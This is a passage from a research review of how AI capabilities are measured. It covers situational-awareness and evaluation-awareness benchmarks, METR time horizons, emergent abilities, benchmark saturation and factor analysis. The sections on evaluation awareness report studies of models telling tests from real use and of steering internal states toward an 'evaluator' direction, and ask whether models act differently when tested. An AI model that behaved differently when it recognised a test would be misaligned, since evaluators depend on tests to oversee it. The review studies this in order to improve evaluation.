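Li, Xu and colleagues more recently tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,456 SAD questions about human needs and influence. The models averaged about 81%, where guessing would give 50%. The instructions said that "you" meant the model itself and not people in general, which removed one way of misreading the questions. The researchers suspect that the scores were helped by safety training and by some developers' standing instructions that models should deny having human experiences. If so, part of the score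 reflects what developers taught models to say about themselves, and a model could learn to say that it has no body without using that fact anywhere else.

SAD scores also correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, takes this as a reason to doubt that SAD measures situational awareness specifically. The correlation alone is not a strong reason, because some of the questions are about facts, and a model that knows more should do better on those. A near-perfect correlation would have been more worrying. But the part of the scores that general knowledge does not explain could come from chance, the format of the questions, or the training just described, rather than from situational awareness. The review's broader criticism is harder to answer. It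 argues that studies in this area mix memorisation, consistent behaviour, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and real self-modelling, without showing that their tests can separate them.

### Telling tests from ordinary use

*Evaluation awareness*, the part of situational awareness that involves distinguishing an evaluation from ordinary use, has become a research topic of its own. Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurements of it. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes this study and improves on its methods.

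Both studies report AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Needham and colleagues' best model reached 0.83 overall, and the best result for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks was 0.95.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues used 746 transcripts: 413 evaluations produced by running current benchmarks, and 333 examples of ordinary use from public collections of chats and coding sessions. They wrote or adapted 20 questions to put to a model after each transcript. Seventeen ask directly about the purpose or origin of the conversation, such as whether it comes from an evaluation. The other three are indirect, and one asks whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer would look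 like. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the set of up to five questions that worked best, because questions chosen for one model could work poorly for another. A transcript's score is the share of these questions for which the model's answer indicates a test.

The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

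The wording of the question greatly affected GPT-5.4's answers. When asked where transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work came from, it identified them as tests at least 89% of the time. When asked whether the motive behind the same transcripts was to get a task done or to measure performance, it almost never identified them as tests. Both benchmarks use realistic tasks, so a model could reasonably give both answers. But an evaluator who had asked only the second question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not recognise these tests.

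The models' judgments also depended on which model had written the transcript. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge ordinary conversations written by each of the six. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as most like ordinary use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. It should have explained none, since all the conversations were ordinary. An uneven mix of writers can even change which judge ranks highest.

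Writing style can reveal that a prompt is a test here, as the lettered options can, and other cues could too. Few people type a four-option chemistry question into a chatbot in perfect English, so a program that counted words and looked for answer options might separate many tests from chats. Its AUROC would be a more demanding baseline than 0.5. The 2026 review of the evidence notes that some models may also have seen public benchmarks during training and remember them.

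### Detecting a test, saying so and acting differently

A model may detect a test without mentioning it, or mention tests whether or not it has detected one. If it said in every conversation that someone might be testing it, it would be right in every test, but its remarks would carry no information. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being evaluated more often as training progressed, with the rate rising from 20% to 80%. The model may have become better at detecting tests or readier to mention them. Comparing this rate with the rate in ordinary conversations would help decide between these explanations.

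Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, separately measured whether six open-weight models detect an evaluation and whether they say so. They used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal states across the pairs and used the resulting direction to score new prompts. At each model's best layer, this score separated real user conversations from questions in the MASK benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

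The models' replies rarely showed awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The internal score also poorly predicted which replies would mention a test. Its correlation with these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen direction.

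When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal state along the direction towards the "evaluator" side, its output referred to tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the four-level scale. The direction can therefore affect output, but it came from prompts containing the words "AI evaluator", and pushing along it may simply bring up the topic of evaluation. The AUROC has a similar weakness, because MASK questions differ from user conversations in more than their purpose.

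A third question is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It may not, just as a student who realises that a quiz won't count may work just as hard on it. To find out, evaluators have to give the model the same task twice and change only the evidence that it is a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues do not attempt this, and describe their benchmark as measuring a capability, not a propensity. They cite other studies in which changing internal signals of this kind altered models' behaviour on safety tests. Those studies show that the signals can influence behaviour, but not how often they do so without intervention.

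Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is plausible if models answer honestly, but nobody has checked whether they do. Even with an upper limit of 0.89, a model might never think about tests unless someone asks.

### Four tasks under the same name

The authors' names for abilities differ even when their questions come from the same source. Li, Xu and colleagues classify awareness by its object: one's own thinking, oneself, other agents, or the rest of the environment. Only the last is situational awareness, which brings them closer to Endsley's meaning. They test it with four tasks:

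- **Causal inference:** the model reads a passage, for example about new fees for electric cars, and picks the likely result.
- **Misuse understanding:** it sees a request such as one for help in spreading a company's leaked documents, and picks a suitable response.
- **Dynamic planning:** it picks the correct plan for a PlanBench problem from several options.
- **Stage judgement:** it answers questions from the stages part of SAD.

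They classify the rest of the SAD material they use, which covers human needs, influence and self-recognition, as self-awareness. The four sets of tasks have little in common, as the table shows.

| Task | SAD | CLEAR (situational awareness) | EvalDetectBench | AwarenessBench (situational awareness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about language models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human needs and influence on the world | Yes | Yes | No | No (under self-awareness) |
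| Recognising its own writing | Yes | No | No | No (under self-awareness) |
| Judging the stage from a short text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judging whether a whole transcript is a test | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cause and effect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recognising misuse | No | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing a plan | No | No | No | Yes |

A model that scores high on SAD will likely score high on CLEAR, because CLEAR's questions come from SAD. A high SAD score implies much less about AwarenessBench, which gives each of its four tasks equal weight. Suppose one model scores 95% on three of the tasks and guesses on the fourth, stage judgement, where guessing gives 27.8%. It averages 78%. Another model judges every stage correctly but guesses on the other three tasks, and averages 42%. The first model appears far more situationally aware from its average, although only the second can tell a test from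 ordinary use.

This example is extreme, but differences in planning alone could easily decide which of two real models ranks higher, since scores on the planning items ranged from about 25%, no better than guessing, to 98%. Correlations between pairs of the 15 abilities in AwarenessBench ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, so for some pairs, models that scored higher on one ability tended to score lower on the other.

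It is less clear whether EvalDetectBench and SAD's stages questions measure the same ability. Both require models to recognise tests, but EvalDetectBench uses whole conversations and the stages questions use short pieces of text. Testing the same models on both would be a start. A later section describes formal methods for comparing test suites.

### Whether to call it awareness

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use words like "aware" and "knows" too freely. They compare recent AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace, who led the project to teach sign language to the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, later reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Earlier enthusiasts had relied on striking anecdotes without asking what simpler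 processes could explain them.

Summerfield and colleagues' main example is Needham and colleagues' claim that models can identify when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the models only sorted transcripts. An image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs, but nobody would say that it knows whether its own computer is indoors.

This is a good objection to the transcript studies, and it also applies to the stages questions in SAD. A model gets those questions only when someone is testing it, so if they were about its real situation, the right answer would always be "testing". The questions are instead about where a quoted text belongs. Such tasks cover part of Berglund and colleagues' second condition and none of their third.

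However, Summerfield and colleagues say that the claim confuses this kind of sorting with "first-person subjective experience", which the definitions do not require. Self-locating knowledge concerns which facts a model applies to itself. Researchers could test for it by adapting the Pangolin experiment so that the training documents described the real model by name and the prompt mentioned neither the name nor the behaviour. Success would be evidence of self-location but would not show whether the model experiences anything. Until someone reports such a result, it is safer to say that a model "sorted transcripts with an AUROC of 0.83" than that it "knew that it was being tested".

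Meertens and colleagues would keep the word "awareness" but treat it as a matter of degree. They define it as a set of abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, and take no position on consciousness. They want evaluations to suit the system's domain, to work for a single machine or a swarm, and to report several dimensions separately. The results should predict a system's performance on tasks and be general enough to compare different systems. A group of firefighting drones and a program that reads medical scans would each get a profile based on tests suited to its own domain.

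This suits the evidence on language models, which may know that they have no body and still be poor at recognising tests. But it also makes the concept very broad. A thermostat stores a target, registers the temperature and acts on the difference, so it seems to have a little awareness. Meertens and colleagues could accept this, since the thermostat's profile would be almost empty. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model can recognise a test needs that particular entry in the profile, because the word "aware" is too general to answer the question. AwarenessBench's average is too general for the same reason, and its four separate scores would be closer to what Meertens and colleagues propose.

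## How the choice of test changes the capability measured

SAD and AwarenessBench can rank the same models differently because they contain different tasks. Evaluators who agree on what to measure still face a milder version of this problem, because their estimate depends on which items they include, how hard those items are, the conditions in which the model works and how they score its answers.

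### The tasks in the suite

One of the best-known measures of AI progress is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the research organisation METR, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, and the model is usually several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

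To find a model's horizon, METR has it attempt each task several times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

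A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may always pass some of them and always fail others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If METR replaced some of the tasks that GPT-5 always fails with equally long ones that it always passes, the horizon would rise even though the model had not changed.

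METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a similar change made in January 2026. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table shows some models' horizons before and after the revision, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
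| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. The longest horizon since 2023 had an estimated doubling time of 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, though the two estimates use slightly different sets of models.

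METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, which are wide because they allow for an entirely new choice of tasks. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. An operationalist would say that METR is now measuring a different quantity.

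A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at problems of this type, so the higher figure may be fair. But a suite with ten such tasks, or none, would have produced a different figure.

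The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and such failures are almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so the best fit is a shallow curve that falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper. The same analysis describes a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for newer models in the table are probably somewhat too high.

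In follow-up work, METR found that horizons also differ in length between fields, though they show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on METR's suite is therefore poor evidence of how well a model would do on two-hour tasks in law or medicine.

### The software around the model

When METR revised its tasks, it also replaced Vivaria, the software it used to run the tests, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. This software gives the model its prompts and tools and relays messages to and from it. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

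GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Both models scored significantly higher with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122, but the difference in its scores was not statistically significant. On the new tasks, each of GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same horizon with either system. Changing the software had a smaller effect than changing the tasks, but it affected some models more than others, so it could alter comparisons between them.

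A model's time horizon also depends on the conditions in which people work, because each task's length is based on how long people take. METR gives people roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. These people know little about the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than an expert would in their own job. If METR had timed people who already knew the project, the measured length of every task would have been shorter, and so would every model's time horizon.

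### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these sudden gains came from the scoring rule.

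Suppose the answer to a sum has *L* digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p^L, and gets L(1 − p) digits wrong on average. For five digits, the results are as follows:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
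| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The first and last columns change at a steady rate. The middle column stays low at first, then climbs quickly, which can look like a new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance jumped in the largest models. When they scored the same outputs by the number of *tokens* (here, digits) that would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that small models that seemed unable to do the arithmetic could solve some problems, but the test had been too short to show it. For example, a model that gets one problem in a thousand right has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-item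 test.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the target answer and the other giving a point only if the model rated the correct option as most likely.

Later studies found jumps that do not depend on the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct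 answer, which can change by any amount, however small.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a jump in performance can be real even though the chance that a model learns the task changes gradually. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of different sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting points, and tested them on sums longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that had not, and these groups remained under a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability had appeared at the larger size.

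Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as emergence under Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

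A smoother score is not always a better measure of the capability. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. The number of wrong tokens barely differed between easy and hard questions and was only weakly related to whether the model got the word right. Similarly, partial credit would give half marks to a model that drops the carry and answers 75 to 37 + 48, even though it has no way of solving the sum. Partial credit helps predict when larger models will succeed, but someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right.

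### When the top models score alike

A test can distinguish between models only if some of its items are neither too easy nor too hard for them. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours and few that the strongest models cannot do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

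Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the models are indistinguishable but may still have room to improve, they call it *stagnated*. Their saturation index uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

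S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly how far the gap between two scores might vary by chance. If the top five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

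The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of items, *n*, but they divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 92%. Their method gives an index of 0.79, or high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.0006, which is in their lowest category. When they recalculated the index with the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five categories. The order is therefore more reliable than the share counted as saturated. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum, so a benchmark on which the top five models tied at 30% would get a 1.

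Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the standard error shrinks as the number of items grows. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The saturation rate was 54.5% for those over five years old and 42.9% for those under two, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much.

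A benchmark may saturate because models have mastered the task, because it lacks harder items, or because it contains mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model's score could therefore stop rising while the model kept improving at programming. Researchers can extend the range of capability measured by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, as described in the next section.

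### Exams written for people

Many benchmarks reuse questions from school and professional exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a good exam for people may be a bad one for models, even if it has the right difficulty and a sensible scoring rule. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways.
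2. A well-designed exam includes questions that would expose each of these misunderstandings.
3. A person who answers all of them correctly therefore understands the concept.
4. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does.
5. Such a model could answer every question correctly without understanding the concept.

For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and asking them for a definition will reveal it. But a model might give the right definition and still write bad haikus.

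Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that would expose every human misunderstanding of a concept a *keystone*. An interpretation of a concept labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and any human interpretation that matches the correct one on a keystone matches it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if its interpretation matches the correct one on a keystone but not everywhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if the possible interpretations are the same for models and people, but it is enough that models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

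"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models can apply concepts that they define correctly. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model was then asked to classify examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, write new examples and edit existing ones. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, compared with 50% for guessing, and failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

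In a second experiment, each model answered a question from MMLU correctly, wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote some deliberately wrong answers, to check that it did not approve everything. About 31% of the time, the model rejected an answer it had meant to be right or approved one it had meant to be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But a model can also grade an answer wrongly through a slip, so not every disagreement shows that it misunderstands the concept.

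*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly, but models that met this stricter requirement did only slightly better on later tasks. The post also criticises the published rates as hard to interpret, because the classification rate of 0.55 is double the actual error rate. This criticism of the presentation is fair, but the post wrongly assumes that the rates for writing and editing were doubled too.

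A bigger problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They describe errors they think no competent person would make, but if people who can define slant rhyme also misclassified a quarter of the examples, the experiment would be much weaker evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways people do not. Their definition is also very strict, since one wrong answer anywhere is enough to count as potemkin understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in research of this kind, failing particular tasks proves the absence of a capability only if capabilities are all-or-nothing.

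None of these objections refutes the argument. Even if the experiment had found no potemkins, anyone who tests a model with a human exam would still be assuming that its errors follow the same patterns as people's errors. Only some conclusions depend on this assumption, and it isn't needed to predict a model's score on more questions from the same source.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, apply a concept the same way when they write something and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers it. Consistency varied widely between models, and their benchmark scores did not explain the differences. In a study of medical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. A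 model can apply a wrong idea consistently, so consistency is weak evidence of understanding.

### What benchmark papers report

Readers can judge how far a score depends on the test only if the test's makers publish the relevant evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, even counting fairly weak evidence such as the use of realistic tasks. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a one-point lead was due to chance.

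Few benchmarks used items selected in a way that would support general conclusions. Only 17.1% included any items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Exact matching, the scoring rule behind many apparent jumps in ability, was used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. These percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

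Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the range of tasks they care about, sample from it and include the same question in several wordings. The renamed planning problems show how much wording can matter. Bean and colleagues add that a small, well-chosen set of items can have higher construct validity than a large one. This is compatible with Akhtar and colleagues' preference for large test sets, because they prefer them for precision, not validity. A later section describes audits of whether each item requires the intended ability.

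### Supporting each step from score to capability

The educational psychologist Michael Kane argued that people who interpret a test score should set out each step of their reasoning and defend it separately. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this *argument-based* view of validity to AI benchmarks and summarise it as

M ∧ A → I

The measurement and the assumptions together must imply the intended inference. They recommend stating the inference, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each assumption, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. They see this as compatible with Borsboom's view that the construct must cause the scores. Borsboom's view is about what makes a test valid, while Kane's is about how to justify a conclusion drawn from the test.

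One example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into categories. A good score may be evidence that a system will do well on new photographs of the same kind. Concluding that it will do well on other image-classification problems requires evidence that those problems are similar enough to ImageNet. Concluding that the field has made progress on image classification in general also requires an argument that ImageNet represents that broader task.

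METR's time horizon can be analysed in the same way, and METR has published evidence about each step.

| Inference | Assumption | Evidence from METR |
|---|---|---|
| From success on these tasks to success on similar ones | The suite is a fair sample | Revising the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% |
| From success rates to a time horizon | The logistic curve fits | Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35% |
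| From software tasks to other fields | Horizons are similar across fields | Absolute horizons differ between fields |
| From test tasks to ordinary jobs | Tidy tasks represent messy ones | Models do worse on messier tasks |

The evidence counts against the assumptions about other fields and ordinary jobs, and shows that the other two hold only roughly. The claim that GPT-5 "can do a few hours of work" should therefore be narrower, for example that it completes about half of METR's self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a few hours. Concluding that GPT-5 can *plan* a few hours ahead would also require evidence that these tasks involve planning, because their length doesn't establish that.

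## Estimating capabilities by comparing many models

METR summarises each model's results in one number, but one cannot tell from that number whether the tasks depend on one capability or several. Psychologists study the same question in people by giving many of them the same tests and examining how the scores correlate. AI researchers have borrowed from them factor analysis, which starts from scores on whole tests, and item response theory, which starts from individual right and wrong answers.

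### Factor analysis

A *factor* is a statistical variable that researchers introduce to explain why scores on several tests vary together. In the simplest version, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, each model has one unobserved value F, and its score on test *j* is

score = loading × factor + error, or x_j = λ_j F + e_j

The *loading* λ_j is how strongly scores on the test depend on the factor. The error e_j covers everything else that affects the score, including chance and any skill that only this test requires. Researchers usually standardise the scores and the factor so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. They also assume that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other.

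Suppose an algebra test has a loading of 0.8 and a geometry test has a loading of 0.7. The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product:

average of (0.8F + e₁)(0.7F + e₂) = 0.8 × 0.7 × average of F² = 0.56

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Three contain an error term and average zero. The remaining term is 0.56F², and F² averages 1 because the factor has a standard deviation of 1. One shared factor with these loadings therefore implies a correlation of 0.56.

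In practice, researchers know the correlations and have to calculate the loadings from them. A single correlation is not enough, since 0.56 could be 0.8 × 0.7 or roughly 0.9 × 0.62. Suppose a third test, on probability, correlates at 0.48 with algebra and 0.42 with geometry. The square of the algebra loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Dividing algebra's correlations with the other two tests by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for geometry and 0.6 for probability.

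With four tests, the data can contradict the theory. Four loadings must now account for six correlations, and a single factor implies, for example, that r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, because both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If algebra correlates strongly with geometry, and French with Spanish, but mathematics and languages correlate only weakly, this equation is false and the researcher needs another factor.

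### Components and the number of factors

To decide how many factors they need, researchers often first find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are *principal components*, and the variance of each is its *eigenvalue*. With standardised scores from five tests, the eigenvalues add up to five.

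*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies this method to 19 models and five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The largest component accounts for 90% of the variance and the next for 7%, which correspond to eigenvalues of about 4.5 and 0.35. Only the first component meets the Kaiser criterion, a common rule that keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1 because the others capture less variance than a single benchmark contributes.

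However, the eigenvalues always average 1, so some exceed 1 even in random data. *Parallel analysis* therefore keeps only eigenvalues larger than those from random data of the same size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used it on 156 models and ten benchmarks and also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The Hull method instead finds the point after which extra factors improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity. These rules can give different answers, so the number of factors is partly the researcher's choice.

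A principal component is a summary of the scores, like the average benchmark score discussed earlier, and has no separate term for error. It therefore tends to account for more variance than a factor does. For the algebra and geometry tests, which correlate at 0.56, the largest component accounts for 78% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 1.56 out of a total of 2). The factor accounts for 64% of the variance in algebra (0.8²) and 49% in geometry (0.7²), an average of 56.5%. Even if the two tests were uncorrelated, the largest component would account for half of the variance. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

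### Rotation

If there are two or more factors, the same correlations fit different descriptions of the factors. The table gives two sets of loadings for the same two tests.

| Test | Language | Number | General | Language minus number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.28 |

When the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. The language and number factors give 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. The general factor and the difference factor give 0.85 × 0.85 − 0.28 × 0.28, which is also 0.64. The same correlation therefore fits either two abilities that both tests draw on, or a general ability plus a tendency to be better at language or at number.

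Moving from one description to the other is called *rotation*, because on a graph it turns the axes without moving the points. It leaves the fit unchanged however many tests and models there are, so we cannot use the data to choose between the two descriptions. Researchers usually choose the rotation in which each test loads strongly on as few factors as possible, since this makes the factors easier to name. Some rotations also let the factors correlate. The toy theory of planning and memory went further by specifying what should happen on each task.

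### Early studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public test suite. The Hull method suggested three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues named them after the tasks with high loadings:

- **Comprehension:** for example, summarising news articles or answering questions about a passage.
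- **Language modelling:** predicting the next word in several kinds of text.
- **Reasoning:** for example, mathematical word problems and abstract patterns.

The factor names fit some tasks better than others. Two of the highest loadings on "reasoning" belonged to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. A deductive reasoning task had a loading of only 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the first two tasks load highly because models have to reason to avoid a readily available stored answer. Training may also explain the pattern, because models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling. The factors may therefore partly separate two ways of training a model.

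The sample was also small, with 29 models used to estimate 351 correlations between 27 tasks. Seventeen of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, which supplied several sizes and versions of the same models. One index of fit was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, found three similar factors.

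Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names and sizes, which left 591. Correlations between scores on 12 tests averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about two thirds of the variance. In people, correlations between mental tests average 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

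Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence. A model could do well on all 12 tests because it had learned more of the relevant material. They also found a narrower factor shared by tests of knowledge and of reading and writing.

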